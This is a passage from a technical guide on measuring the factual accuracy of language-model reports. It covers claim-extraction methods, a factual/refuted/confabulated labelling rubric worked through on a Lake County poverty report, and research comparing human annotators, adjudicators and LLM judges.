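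3. **Disambiguation.** The model looks for unclear references and for grammar with more than one reading. For example, a sentence that AI has advanced renewable energy and agriculture "at Company A and Company B" could mean both fields at both companies or one at each. If the context would lead most readers to the same interpretation, the model rewrites the sentence to make it explicit. If not, it discards the whole sentence.
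4. **Decomposition.** The model splits what remains into claims that make sense on their own, and puts any context it has inferred in square brackets.

Metropolitansky and Larson tested the method on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, using GPT-4o to extract the claims. Their entailment test checks whether a claim must be true if the source text is true, which catches claims that the extractor has distorted or invented. Their coverage test divides each sentence into pieces of information, labels each piece as verifiable or not, and checks which ones appear in the claims. A good method includes the verifiable pieces and omits the rest.

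Claimify was compared with VeriScore, SAFE and DnD. *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) describes DnD, which splits sentences and restores missing context in one step.

| Method | Claims tested for entailment | Entailed by the source | Verifiable pieces included | Unverifiable pieces omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
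| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

VeriScore's claims were faithful to the text but left out almost half of the verifiable information. If the missing information contains more errors than the rest, the report's score will be too high. DnD missed little, but about one in nine of its claims didn't follow from the source, so an annotator could mark a report down for a claim it doesn't contain. GPT-4o also judged entailment and coverage in these tests. The researchers' own entailment labels differed from GPT-4o's on five of 80 claims, and the researchers agreed with 97 percent of the coverage labels they reviewed.

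Claimify had the best balance, but its aim differs from that of a three-label evaluation. Metropolitansky and Larson designed it to extract only claims that evidence could show to be true or false, so it discards recommendations. Its selection step would presumably drop the closing advice in the Oregon report, and might drop the landscapes phrase too. Removing that step lowered Claimify's combined coverage score from 83.7 to 54.4 percent. However, the score falls when unverifiable material is included, and the Satyrn labels are meant to count some of that material.

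The disambiguation step can also make a report look more accurate than it is, because it excludes unclear sentences from the count. With the three models tested, it excluded between 2.4 and 5.4 percent of sentences. An evaluator who uses Claimify should have someone read the excluded sentences and add back any that make a claim.

### Pronouns and lost context

A claim can lose part of its meaning when it is separated from its paragraph. Min and colleagues' method took the claim "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, which nobody can check without knowing who "his" refers to. Many later systems therefore add a revision step. In *FACTREASONER* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025), for example, this step replaces pronouns and incomplete names with full names from the text.

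A missing date is harder to notice than a pronoun. One Satyrn report by the small model Mistral-7B gives 10.23 percent as the average poverty rate "across all the years in question". The evidence gives that figure for 2020 alone, and 12.28 percent for 2010. If the extracted claim leaves out the years, an annotator will find 10.23 percent in the evidence and probably label the claim factual. Metropolitansky and Larson acknowledge that Claimify may miss such cases, because a sentence with no date contains no ambiguous phrase to detect.

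Adding context can also cause errors. Wanner and colleagues imagine a text that describes Quentin Tarantino as one of the most influential directors of 1930s cinema. The claim "He was a director" is true. If the revision step turns it into "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director", the claim becomes false, and the correct part no longer receives credit. If context is added before splitting, the same background fact can appear under several sentences and count each time.

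Metropolitansky and Larson propose a test of whether a claim has enough context. They write a second version with as much context as possible, search for evidence on both, and compare the verdicts. Suppose a podcast about electric vehicles mentions John Smith's support for government regulations. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" leaves out the topic of electric vehicles, so a search might find him opposing regulation of healthcare, and a checker would then call the claim false. A claim that "the court" halted the Florida recount in 2000 needs no more context, because only one court fits. With Google as the search engine, 80.6 percent of Claimify's claims had a satisfactory result, compared with about 78 percent for each of the other three methods.

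Human annotators can avoid much of this trouble by marking claims in the report itself instead of copying them into a separate list. They then read each claim in its paragraph.

### How much the method changes the score

Wanner and colleagues measured how these choices changed the scores of a fixed set of biographies written by 12 language models. When they split the text without restoring context, the average score was 33.0 percent. When they used the joint method, DnD, and added context to each claim, it was 47.7 percent. When they gave the checker both the claim and a fuller version of its sentence, the highest average was 61.5 percent. The checker was a small model from 2023, and a stronger one might be less sensitive to wording. But a difference of 28 points is larger than many of the gaps between the systems that such scores are used to compare.

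Even with more recent models, different methods can still produce very different numbers of claims from the same text. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, applied three methods to 200 long answers, using a 2026 model for each. RefChecker, which writes each claim as a subject, a relation and an object, produced 5,198 claims, VeriScore produced 10,686, and their own method, TriQua, produced 10,032.

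TriQua keeps details such as dates attached to a claim but scores them separately. Suppose a text says that France is in Europe and that it had 64.5 million people in 2026, excluding its overseas departments, and only the year is wrong. VeriScore extracts two claims and the second fails, so the score is 50 percent. TriQua counts four units (the location, the population, the year and the exclusion) and only the year fails, so the score is 75 percent. TriQua counts repeated units only once.

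On ChatGPT biographies, TriQua's scores differed from human scores by about 8 points on average, compared with 9 to 10 points when the researchers scored each claim as a whole. The improvement is modest, and the comparison may favour small units because the human scores were based on Min and colleagues' atomic facts.

Small claims also make it easier to raise a score by adding safe statements. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that common metrics credit any supported claim, even one irrelevant to the request. When they removed irrelevant claims, the share of supported claims fell by 4 to 15 points for every training method that produced long answers. The blueprints in the Satyrn study limit this problem by specifying what a report should contain. An evaluator without such a specification could tag irrelevant claims and check whether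 removing them changes the ranking of systems.

Occasional mistakes in dividing a report seem to affect scores much less than the choice of method does. *VetScore* (2026), which scores answers to veterinary questions, includes a manual check of 120 divided passages. Eleven had problems, such as a slight change of meaning or an unresolved pronoun. Correcting them changed the affected scores by an average of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average over all 120 passages by 0.006. Dividing every system's reports in the same way is therefore more important than perfecting each division.

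Splitting doesn't always make checking more accurate either. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that GPT-4 performed almost the same when it checked atomic facts instead of whole claims, at two to four times the cost. Liu and colleagues found that checking short claims whole, against evidence supplied with them, gave the best overall results. Splitting made the checker too strict, because one doubtful part failed the whole claim. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting helped on one dataset when each smaller claim came with its own matching evidence, but made almost no difference when the evidence for the original claim was repeated for each one.

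When the fact list has only nine sentences, an annotator can check each claim against the whole list, so claims don't need to be split further to make the evidence easier to find. They only need to be small enough for correct and incorrect statements to be counted separately, and the list items, dates and comparisons in the Satyrn rubric probably are.

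## Assigning the labels, with a report worked through

After dividing a report into claims, the annotator gives each claim one of the three labels. The Satyrn rubric defines the labels but doesn't put them in order. Asking these questions in turn applies the same definitions and makes it harder to miss a step:

1. Does the evidence state the claim, in the same words or in an accepted paraphrase? If so, the claim is factual.
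2. Does a statement in the evidence contradict the claim? If so, the claim is refuted.
3. Can one unambiguous calculation from the evidence settle the claim? If the result agrees with the claim, it is factual. If the result disagrees, it is refuted.
4. If none of these applies, the claim is confabulated.

A calculation is unambiguous if any careful annotator would choose the same figures and do the same thing with them, even if it takes more than one step. For example, Satyrn's fact list for Lake County, Illinois, gives a poverty rate of 8.74 percent in 2010 and 6.58 percent in 2020. A claim that the rate fell by 2.16 percentage points is factual, because one subtraction confirms it. A claim that the rate fell every year is confabulated, because the list has no figures for the years in between.

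The third question is the easiest to skip. An annotator who stops when a claim's wording isn't in the fact list will label both correct inferences and miscalculations as confabulated.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) tested how much the form of the instructions matters. People labeled 900 answers to short factual questions as hallucinated or not, and language models then did the same task. For GPT-5-mini, turning the instructions into a decision tree made no detectable difference to its agreement with the human labels. Agreement improved when the model was told not to count information as an error merely because the reference answer lacked it. Distinguishing claims the reference doesn't mention from claims it contradicts therefore probably matters more than the layout of the questions, although a fixed order may still help human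 annotators.

### The Lake County report, claim by claim

Mistral-7B's report on poverty in Lake County is a useful example because it is short and includes factual, refuted and confabulated claims. Satyrn gave the model eleven sentences of facts about counties with populations over 100,000. They cover Lake County's poverty rate in 2010 and 2020, the average, lowest and highest county rates in each year, the percentage changes, and the flawed comparison with all other counties.

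Sterbentz and colleagues published the report without labels for its claims. The labels in the table and in all the examples after it were assigned independently using their rubric, and may differ from theirs. A fall between two figures counts as one claim in the table, following the rubric's rule for trends.

| Claim | Times made | Relevant fact | Calculation | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake County's poverty rate fell | 2 | 8.74% in 2010, 6.58% in 2020 | 6.58 is below 8.74 | Factual |
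| It dropped from 8.74% to 6.58% | 2 | Both figures listed | None | Factual |
| This was a 24.71% reduction | 2 | Change of -24.71% | None | Factual |
| The average for all counties in the United States fell more slowly | 1 | No mention of the United States | None possible | Confabulated |
| The average for all counties fell by 16.69% | 1 | Change of -16.69% | None | Factual |
| Lake County's reduction was larger than the average | 2 | Changes of -24.71% and -16.69% | 24.71 is above 16.69 | Factual |
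| The average in 2010 was 12.28% | 1 | Figure listed | None | Factual |
| Lake County's initial rate was above the average | 2 | 8.74% and 12.28% | 8.74 is below 12.28 | Refuted |
| The lowest county rate in 2010 was 4.63% | 1 | Figure listed | None | Factual |
| The highest county rate in 2010 was 18.03% | 1 | Figure listed | None | Factual |
| Lake County's initial rate was closer to the maximum than the minimum | 1 | 8.74%, 4.63% and 18.03% | 9.29 points from the maximum, 4.11 from the minimum | Refuted |
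| The average had dropped to 10.23% by 2020 | 1 | 12.28% and 10.23% | 10.23 is below 12.28 | Factual |
| Lake County reached 6.58% in 2020 | 1 | Figure listed | None | Factual |
| This was below the new average | 1 | 6.58% and 10.23% | 6.58 is below 10.23 | Factual |
| The lowest county rate in 2020 was 3.84% | 1 | Figure listed | None | Factual |
| The highest county rate in 2020 was 14.18% | 1 | Figure listed | None | Factual |
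| The improvement was significant | 1 | No standard for "significant" | None possible | Confabulated |
| Lake County moved closer to the lower end of the range | 1 | Its rate and the minimum in each year | 4.11 points above the minimum, then 2.74 | Factual |

Of the 23 claims, 18 are factual (78 percent), three are refuted (13 percent) and two are confabulated (9 percent). The rubric has no rule for repeated claims. Counting each distinct claim once gives 14 factual claims out of 18, also 78 percent, but the refuted share drops to 11 percent because the model made one mistake twice. Mistral-7B's reports from Satyrn's sentences averaged 89 percent factual, 4 percent refuted and 7 percent confabulated. Either this report is less accurate than most, or the labels here are stricter than the study's.

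Every figure in the report matches the fact list. Both mistakes are comparisons made in words, so a check that only matched numbers would miss them. An attentive reader could catch one without the fact list, because the claim that Lake County was above the average comes right after a sentence giving that average as 12.28 percent.

The claim about the United States is confabulated because the list doesn't give the location of the counties it compares. The paper's citations for this dataset are all to series for Cook County, Illinois, so the other counties could also be in Illinois, and the comparison may not be national.

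In the table, later mentions of "all counties" are taken to mean the group in the fact list, which uses almost the same phrase. If they refer back to the United States instead, four more claims change from factual to confabulated, and the factual share falls from 78 to 61 percent. The first reading seems better because the later figures match the list exactly, but all annotators need to use the same reading.

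The last claim in the table also has two readings. Lake County moved closer to the minimum in percentage points, but the whole range shrank over the decade, which could have caused that by itself. Lake County also moved closer as a share of the range, from 31 percent of the way up from the minimum in 2010 to 26 percent in 2020. The claim holds under both readings, so the choice doesn't affect the label.

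### Other reports on Lake County

The same fact list can be used to label claims in the study's other reports on the county. GPT-4, writing from the same sentences, described the range between the lowest and highest county rates as narrowing. This claim isn't in the list, but it is factual because subtracting the listed rates gives a range of 13.40 points in 2010 (18.03 minus 4.63) and 10.34 points in 2020 (14.18 minus 3.84).

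GPT-4 wrote that the county's "efforts have resulted in a decrease in poverty". The decrease is factual, but the claim that the county's efforts produced it is confabulated because the list contains nothing about policies or causes. GPT-4 also called the trend a sign of "an improving quality of life". Lower poverty may well improve people's lives, but this claim is also confabulated because the list doesn't measure quality of life, which can't be calculated from poverty rates.

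GPT-4's description of the other counties as having "similar population sizes" is less obvious to label because it sounds like a harmless paraphrase. The facts cover counties with more than 100,000 residents, which could include some many times larger than others. They don't support the claim that the sizes are similar, so the claim is confabulated.

Mistral-7B made different mistakes when it received raw tables instead of sentences. Its report gives the 2020 average, 10.23 percent, as the average for "all the years in question", which it identifies as 2010 and 2020. The claim is refuted because the 2010 average was higher, so any average of the two must be above 10.23. If "all the years" meant every year of the decade, the list couldn't confirm or refute the claim, and the label would be confabulated.

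The next sentence in that report gives 3.84 percent as the lowest rate in those years and 14.18 percent as the highest. The first figure is factual, because it is below the 2010 minimum of 4.63 percent. The second is refuted, because one county had a rate of 18.03 percent in 2010.

### The report on Judge Kim

The Satyrn paper also includes a report that ranks Judge Young B Kim by number of cases. According to the fact list, Kim had 7,142 cases and ranked 18th of 2,878 judges. GPT-4 placed Kim in the "top 1%". Dividing 18 by 2,878 gives 0.63 percent, so the claim is factual even though no percentage appears in the list.

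The report also cites the caseload as evidence of "a high level of experience and dedication". This claim is confabulated, since a count of cases doesn't measure dedication. It may not be a fair measure of experience either. The dataset has ten years of dockets from Northern Illinois but apparently only those from 2016 for other districts, so judges in Northern Illinois could rank higher just because the data cover more of their work.

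The report ends by claiming there is "room for growth" compared with the judges who have the most cases. This assumes that a larger caseload is better. Nothing in the list supports that assumption, so this claim is also confabulated.

### Rules for borderline claims

The rubric has rules for some difficult cases and covers the others with the general instruction "when in doubt, use your best judgment". The table compares the rubric's rules with suggested rules for a new project.

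| Kind of claim | Satyrn rubric | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded figure | Best judgment | Accept it if the figure in the evidence rounds to it |
| Vague statement | Best judgment | Check every reasonable reading, and label it confabulated if they give different answers |
| Qualifier such as "greatly" | Ignore it | Ignore it unless it can be checked or is the whole point of the claim |
| Cause | Best judgment | Factual only if the evidence states the cause |
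| Value judgment | Confabulated | Confabulated unless the prompt or the evidence sets the standard |
| Recommendation | Confabulated | Confabulated, but label any factual premise separately |
| Correct outside knowledge | Confabulated if it is a definition; otherwise only the general definitions apply | Confabulated, with a tag if other evidence shows it is true |
| Sentence that is partly wrong | Several claims can share a sentence | Split it if each part could be true without the other |

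### Rounding

*LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared people and language models at marking errors in texts written from data. Its guidelines for weather forecasts accept both 10.71°C and 11°C if the data give 10.71. The models still sometimes marked rounded values as misleading, so the rounding rule needs to be explicit and cover every kind of figure in the reports.

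Under the suggested rule, "about 25 percent" is a factual description of Lake County's 24.71 percent reduction. "More than 25 percent" is refuted, because the reduction was less than 25 percent, even though it rounds to 25. An initial poverty rate of "8 percent" is also refuted, because the actual rate of 8.74 percent rounds to 9.

Annotators should use unrounded figures in their own calculations. Rounding Lake County's rates to 9 and 7 percent first would give a reduction of 22 percent and make the correct figure look wrong.

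### Vague and misleading statements

The requirement for an unambiguous calculation suggests a rule for vague wording. A claim is factual if every reasonable reading of it agrees with the evidence, and refuted if every reasonable reading conflicts with the evidence. If the readings lead to different labels, the evidence hasn't settled the claim, so it is confabulated.

For example, the report on rents in Los Angeles puts the city in the "middle range of rental costs". Los Angeles has the 15th highest rent of 538 regions, but that rent, $2,923, is only 8 percent of the way from the lowest to the highest. Neither measure puts it in the middle, so the claim is refuted. Without the doubtful Glenwood Springs rent, Los Angeles would be 55 percent of the way up, but the annotator has to use the same evidence as the model, which included that rent.

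Another of GPT-4's reports on Lake County describes a "general trend towards lower poverty rates across all counties" of similar size. The list supports this claim if it means that the average fell, but neither supports nor refutes it if it means that rates fell in each county. The two readings lead to different labels, and under the rule the claim is confabulated.

Some vague statements are true of almost any subject. Sterbentz and colleagues report that GPT-4 without data made many of these, such as that a value was above the minimum but "not quite at the maximum". These statements are factual but give the reader almost no information. Tagging them would show how much of a system's accuracy depends on them. In its report on Lake County, the same system often wrote letters instead of numbers, such as "X%" for the 2010 poverty rate. A sentence whose only figure is a placeholder makes no claim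 about that figure, so there is nothing to label.

A precise, true statement can still mislead. Code Interpreter's report on an Illinois school district gives the district's dropout rate as 4.1 percent, compared with an average of 6.31 percent, and concludes that the district is "performing above average". But the report also ranks the district 208th of 274 by dropout rate, from lowest to highest. If these figures are right, most districts have lower rates than this one, and a few very high rates (up to 55.2 percent) raise the average.

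The Satyrn labels don't cover this problem, because the comparison with the average is correct. Kasner and colleagues use a separate "misleading" category for facts that are technically true but leave out important information or distort the context. A three-label study could tag such claims as "misleading" and still count them as factual, which would leave the main totals unchanged.

Annotators can also disagree about what a technical term means. Some of Thomson and Reiter's annotators took "frontcourt" in basketball to mean three players and others two, so they disagreed about whether a sentence was wrong. Thomson and Reiter tried adding a glossary but dropped it, partly because annotators who thought they knew a term might not look it up. Showing the definition beside the claim may work better than putting it in a separate document.

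### Qualifiers such as "greatly"

The annotator applies the rubric's rule by removing the qualifier and checking what is left. Mistral-7B used "significant", "substantial" and "considerable" in different sentences about Lake County's decrease, but for each sentence the annotator checks only whether the rate fell.

This saves annotators from arguing about how large a "substantial" change has to be, but it leaves exaggeration unrecorded. If the poverty rate had fallen only from 8.74 to 8.70 percent, a claim that it "greatly decreased" would still count as factual. Annotators could use the "misleading" tag for extreme cases.

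The rule shouldn't apply to words with a checkable meaning, such as "nearly", "only" and "more than double", because they affect what the evidence has to show. It also can't apply when the qualifier is the claim itself. Removing "significant" from the Mistral-7B sentence "This improvement was significant" leaves nothing to check, so the table treats the sentence as a value judgment and labels it confabulated.

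### Causes, judgments and recommendations

Causal claims are easy to miss because they often share a sentence with correct figures. Words such as "because", "led to" and "resulted in" can signal one. The figures show that Lake County's poverty rate fell, but the claim that the county's efforts caused the fall needs evidence about causes. In a report based on documents, a causal claim can be factual if one of the documents states it, though the evidence might only show that someone holds that opinion.

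A positive or negative word doesn't make a claim confabulated if the prompt sets a standard that supports it. Satyrn's prompt for Lake County includes the instruction that lower values "are considered better", so an annotator can accept that the fall in poverty was an "improvement". The rubric treats definitions in the prompt as part of the context, and it seems consistent to do the same with standards. "Improving quality of life" is still confabulated because the standard doesn't cover quality of life.

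Other studies treat judgments differently. Kasner and colleagues told annotators to ignore subjective statements such as "a lightweight smartphone". But their example of a statement that can't be checked from the data was that both football teams "display aggressive play", so even under their guidelines a subjective statement can be hard to tell from an unsupported one.

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) does count such material. It contains nearly 18,000 model-written responses, with labels on the words that the supplied documents or data don't support. The labels separate "evident" unsupported information, such as invented details, from "subtle" cases, which include inferred insights and sentiments. An evaluator could tag confabulated claims as evident or subtle to distinguish an invented statistic from a remark about a judge's dedication.

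The main risk in labeling a recommendation is overlooking a factual premise. Suppose a report advised Lake County to spend more on welfare because its poverty rate was above average in 2010. The advice would be labeled confabulated, but the premise is a separate claim and would be labeled refuted. Labeling the whole sentence confabulated would hide the false premise.

### Correct outside knowledge

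The report on Judge Kim expands the database term "UCID" as "unique case identification". This is plausible and probably helps the reader, but it counts as confabulated because the fact list doesn't explain the abbreviation. A correct definition of standard deviation would also count as confabulated if the list didn't include it.

Niu and colleagues follow the same principle. If a model adds that a restaurant accepts credit cards and nothing in the source mentions payment, they label the addition a hallucination even though it may be true. They argue that models often get such details wrong, partly because their knowledge can be out of date. They also tag these cases "implicit_true" so that other researchers can treat them differently.

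*FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark of errors in summaries, separates "benign" hallucinations from "unwanted" ones. An addition is benign if world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it and a reader would find it acceptable. This is closer to how an editor might judge a report, but annotators have to decide what readers would accept.

Valjakka and colleagues go further and don't count correct additions as errors. If the reference answer is only "Blue", their guidelines accept "Blue, specifically a shade known as cerulean". They count "Paris, founded in 1887" as hallucinated because the date is wrong, even though Paris is the correct answer.

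When their instructions counted anything not in the reference as an error, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 Mistral-7B answers that the human annotator had accepted. When the instructions allowed correct additions, it flagged 40. The references in these datasets are very short, so a longer fact list would probably produce a smaller difference.

To convert Satyrn labels to this standard, an evaluator would need to check the confabulated claims again and count only those that are both specific and wrong.

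Missing values need their own rule. Niu and colleagues found that models sometimes read an empty field as "no". For example, if a restaurant's Wi-Fi field is empty, a model might write that it has no Wi-Fi. The researchers label such a claim unsupported and add a "due_to_null" tag. Under the Satyrn labels, the claim is confabulated, because an empty field neither supports nor contradicts it.

### Sentences that are partly wrong

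The annotator should label the parts of a sentence separately when each could be true without the other. Mistral-7B's sentence about the lowest and highest poverty rates therefore contains one factual claim and one refuted claim.

Dates, places and groups usually can't be separated from the figures they describe. In the claim about the average for all the years, marking "10.23 percent" correct on its own would reward the model for copying a number whose meaning it got wrong.

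Some sentences are still hard to split. Thomson and Reiter describe a report that said a basketball player "led the bench", although the player had started the game and played badly. Some annotators marked two errors, because the player neither led nor came off the bench, and others marked one. Either choice is defensible, but for a three-label study, one refuted claim seems simpler because the phrase makes a single point about the player's role.

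They also ask whether a pronoun repeats an earlier mistake. In one sentence, the wrong team leads for most of the game, "as they led by double-digits". A reader would form two false beliefs about that team, so it makes sense to count two refuted claims. The annotator could note that both come from one wrong name, which would help a developer count the separate faults to fix.

### When the annotator is still unsure

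Written rules seem to help, though they won't settle every case. Kasner and colleagues tested two language models with and without detailed guidelines and compared the models' annotations with their own. On an overlap score from 0 to 1, removing the guidelines lowered Llama 3.3 from 0.20 to 0.11 and DeepSeek-R1 from 0.25 to 0.20. The scores were low even with the guidelines, so much disagreement remained.

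Under their guidelines, annotators skip anything they aren't sure about. That works when the task is to mark only definite errors, but in a three-label study every claim affects the total. Skipping doubtful claims would remove them from the score, and treating them as correct would raise the score.

*FaithBench* has a "questionable" category for cases where the answer may depend on who is asked. In a three-label study, it would be better to assign the most likely label, mark the claim as doubtful and record the interpretation used. The evaluator can then recalculate the score under the other interpretation, as with "all counties" in the Lake County report.

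## Who does the labelling: people, language models and adjudicators

Two annotators can follow the same rules and still produce different labels, because one notices an error that the other misses. Researchers can label the claims themselves or give the work to paid crowd workers, subject experts, or an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to label claims. Many projects combine several of these and send disputed claims to an adjudicator, who makes the final decision.

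Error recall and precision help in comparing annotators. Recall is the share of the real errors in a text that an annotator finds, and precision is the share of the annotator's reported errors that are real. If a report contains ten errors and an annotator marks five claims as wrong, four of them correctly, recall is 40 percent and precision is 80 percent. Both calculations need a set of labels treated as correct, and mistakes in that set distort the results.

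### Authors, crowd workers and experts

The two authors who labelled the Satyrn reports knew the rubric well, but they also had an interest in the result. They could often have guessed which system wrote a report, for example from the placeholders GPT-4 used when it had no data. Removing system names and shuffling the reports would help a little, and someone outside the project could label a sample as a check. Sterbentz and colleagues list manual labelling as a limitation because it makes larger evaluations difficult.

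Crowd workers are cheaper than most experts, but the quality of their work varies. Kasner and colleagues hired them to mark errors in 1,200 short texts that language models had written from weather, football and product data. They tested 230 people and kept the best 50. They then checked 108 of the resulting annotations and judged only 45 percent correct.

Language models did about as well. In a sample that also covered a propaganda-detection task, 49.5 percent of their annotations were correct, and 56 percent were correct for models that reason step by step before answering. Labelling 1,000 texts cost about $500 with crowd workers and $3.60 with o3-mini, one of the stronger models in the test. These percentages cover only the errors that annotators marked, so they don't show how many they missed.

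Expert labelling takes a lot of time. For *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) asked 25 clinicians to check summaries of hospital stays against the patients' records. Three clinicians labelled each of the 13,290 statements, which took 1,618 hours, or about 2.4 minutes per label. A majority vote settled most statements. Two more physicians labelled the 478 still in dispute, and if they disagreed, they discussed the statement with a third until they reached a consensus.

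Annotators' expertise can also be narrow. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) ran a pilot on long research reports written by AI agents. A specialist in one branch of language-model research worked more slowly and made more errors when checking a report on a neighbouring branch. Second annotators who were slightly outside their field often deferred to the first, which can raise agreement without making the labels more accurate. Annotators also lost concentration over long sessions.

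For reports like Satyrn's, where the evidence is a short fact list, annotators mainly need patience and basic arithmetic. Subject knowledge helps them interpret technical terms, but it may also lead them to accept a true claim that isn't in the list.

### How many errors a first reading misses

Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, measured how many errors annotators overlook. They collected 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and about infectious diseases in children, and split them into sections at line breaks. For 140 answers, they used a prompt meant to introduce a factual error.

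The twenty first-pass annotators were eight medical professionals, six students training for medical professions and six AI researchers. They read the answers and marked a section as wrong if it contained a false claim or misstated how certain, risky or urgent something was. GPT-5 then judged the sections that contained claims. Its prompt included a warning that errors were fairly rare and an instruction to report one only if it was very confident.

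Adjudicators reviewed 834 sections. In 402 of them, the first-pass annotators had disagreed, and in 389 only GPT-5 had reported an error. Another 35 should have contained a planted error, but nobody had marked one. In the remaining eight, the annotators had found an error that GPT-5 missed.

Doctors in general practice and fact-checkers adjudicated each section. The doctors, paid $130 an hour, relied on their existing knowledge and the earlier reviewers' comments. The fact-checkers, paid about $30 an hour, also had to look for a reliable source. The doctors found errors in 692 sections and the fact-checkers in 596. Cecil and Freedman excluded a few sections from their recall and precision calculations because two adjudicators of the same kind disagreed.

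The reference labels combine the adjudicators' decisions with the undisputed first-pass labels, and both the annotators and the judge were tested against them. The last row of the table uses only the labels on which all the first-pass annotators agreed.

| Labels treated as correct | Annotator tested | Precision | Error recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| With doctors' adjudication | Individual first-pass annotators | 87% | 21% |
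| With fact-checkers' adjudication | Individual first-pass annotators | 75% | 20% |
| With doctors' adjudication | GPT-5 judge | 90% | 71% |
| With fact-checkers' adjudication | GPT-5 judge | 90% | 80% |
| Unanimous first-pass labels only | GPT-5 judge | 2% | 83% |

A first-pass annotator found only about one error in five, though most of the errors they reported were real. The missed errors weren't all trivial. Before reading any comments, the doctors judged that 35 percent of the sections contained an error serious enough to hinder a patient's actions or understanding.

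The medical professionals had the lowest recall of the first-pass annotators, at 11 to 12 percent, compared with 22 to 23 percent for students and 35 to 37 percent for AI researchers. This comparison is rough because the groups read different sections. One possible reason for the gap is that students and AI researchers had to find at least one source for each answer, while the medical professionals could rely on what they already knew.

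The instructions explain part of the low recall. First-pass annotators didn't have to check references or record missing information, but adjudicators sometimes counted citation problems and missing information as errors. In the doctors' adjudication, 21 percent of the sections with errors had comments about citations and 22 percent had comments about missing information. Excluding all those sections would raise recall only to about 37 percent, even if first-pass annotators had found none of the errors in them.

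Asking annotators for an overall rating wouldn't solve the problem. Most of the longer answers that received the highest possible accuracy rating had an error in at least one section.

Checking a report against nine sentences is much easier than checking medical advice against everything on the web, so annotators in a study like Satyrn's should miss fewer errors. Measuring how many they miss is still worthwhile, because each missed error counts as a factual claim and raises the system's score.

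### Why the judge's precision looked like 2 percent

The last row of the table uses 1,339 sections on which all the first-pass annotators agreed. They marked an error in only six. GPT-5 found five of the six, but it also flagged errors in a few hundred sections that the annotators had all passed as correct. Each of these counted as a false alarm, which reduced GPT-5's precision to 2 percent. Adjudicators then reviewed the errors GPT-5 had flagged and confirmed most of them.

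Keeping only unanimous labels can make an accurate judge look unreliable. Suppose a text has 100 errors, and two annotators each find 20 percent of them independently. Both will find about four, only one will find another 32, and both will miss 64. If the evaluator keeps only unanimous labels, the 32 disputed errors are dropped from the test and the 64 missed ones count as correct text. A perfect judge would flag all 68 remaining errors, but only four would match the labels, a precision of 6 percent. With three such annotators, precision would be about 1.5 percent. Real annotators don't miss errors independently, because some errors are easier to see, but the effect is the same.

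Adding more annotators and requiring them all to agree can make for a less fair test of an LLM judge. An evaluator should read some of the judge's false alarms before dismissing it for raising them.

The adjudicated labels are biased in the judge's favour. GPT-5, the judge, helped determine which sections the adjudicators saw, so they had a chance to confirm every error that it alone had found. Errors that both the judge and the annotators missed were mostly left out of the review and counted as correct text, so the true recall of both was probably lower than the table shows.

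To estimate the judge's advantage, Cecil and Freedman ran GPT-5 nine more times and Gemini 3.5 Flash nine times, without sending the new results to adjudicators. GPT-5's median recall fell to 67 percent against the doctors' labels and 74 percent against the fact-checkers'. Gemini's was 59 and 65 percent. Precision was between 81 and 83 percent for both models, though some of the results counted as false alarms may have been real errors that no adjudicator had seen. Gemini is the fairer test because repeated runs of GPT-5 are likely to find many of the errors it found before. Gemini's recall was still about three times that of a first-pass annotator.

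### When a comment persuades the adjudicator

The adjudicating doctors also read comments from the judge and the first-pass annotators, which could have influenced them. They first gave an opinion without the comments. They found an error in 65 percent of cases, found none in 22 percent, and needed to do more research in 12 percent. Those who hadn't found an error then read the comments and answered again, and another 20 percent of all judgments changed to "error".

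The wording of the second question probably encouraged this, because it told the doctors to assume that the comments were correct. All but two of the sections they had been unable to judge without research ended up with an error label. The fact-checkers had also been unsure at first about 35 percent of sections, but they then looked for sources. In almost a quarter of those cases, they found evidence that the section was correct.

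The doctors and fact-checkers weren't unsure about the same sections, so the difference doesn't prove that comments misled the doctors. The judge also had 90 percent precision with both groups, which suggests that most of its comments were sound. But Cecil and Freedman warn that a compelling but incorrect comment could have undue influence, and their design can't show how often that happened.

### Experts reviewing a model's verdicts

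Huang and colleagues' main study provides more direct evidence, because the researchers knew the correct label for some claims. The experts were PhD students who checked AI-written research reports in fields where they had published. They had written the questions the reports answered, and each chose the reports they felt most confident checking.

The experts labelled whole sentences as supported, inconclusive or contradictory, using the wider scientific literature as evidence. These labels are close to factual, confabulated and refuted, but one contradicted or unsettled part determines the label for the whole sentence. A sentence is contradictory if a reliable source contradicts any part of it and no equally strong evidence supports that part. It is inconclusive if nothing is contradicted but some part remains unsettled.

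Among the 621 sentences in the test set, the researchers hid 143 whose correct labels they knew. They made 120 of these by putting an error into a real sentence, for example by reversing cause and effect or removing an important qualification. The other 23 were narrow, cited statements the researchers had checked against the source. The experts knew that the work included hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

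Working alone, the experts labelled 60.8 percent of the hidden sentences correctly. In each of three later rounds, an AI agent checked the same sentences and gave a verdict with reasons. When the agent disagreed with the current label, the expert reviewed the dispute and kept or changed the label. The researchers told the experts that both they and the agent might be wrong. Accuracy rose to 80.4 percent after the first review, 85.3 percent after the second and 90.9 percent after the third, with a stronger agent each time.

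Because 120 of the 143 hidden sentences were false, an annotator who rejected every sentence would be 84 percent accurate. The accuracy figure therefore mostly measures how many planted errors the experts caught, and is a poor measure of how often they rejected true sentences. The experts also returned to the same sentences in each round, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time.

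The published percentages for the experts' changes of mind match the first review round. Converted to counts, they are:

| Expert alone | Agent | Expert after review | Hidden sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
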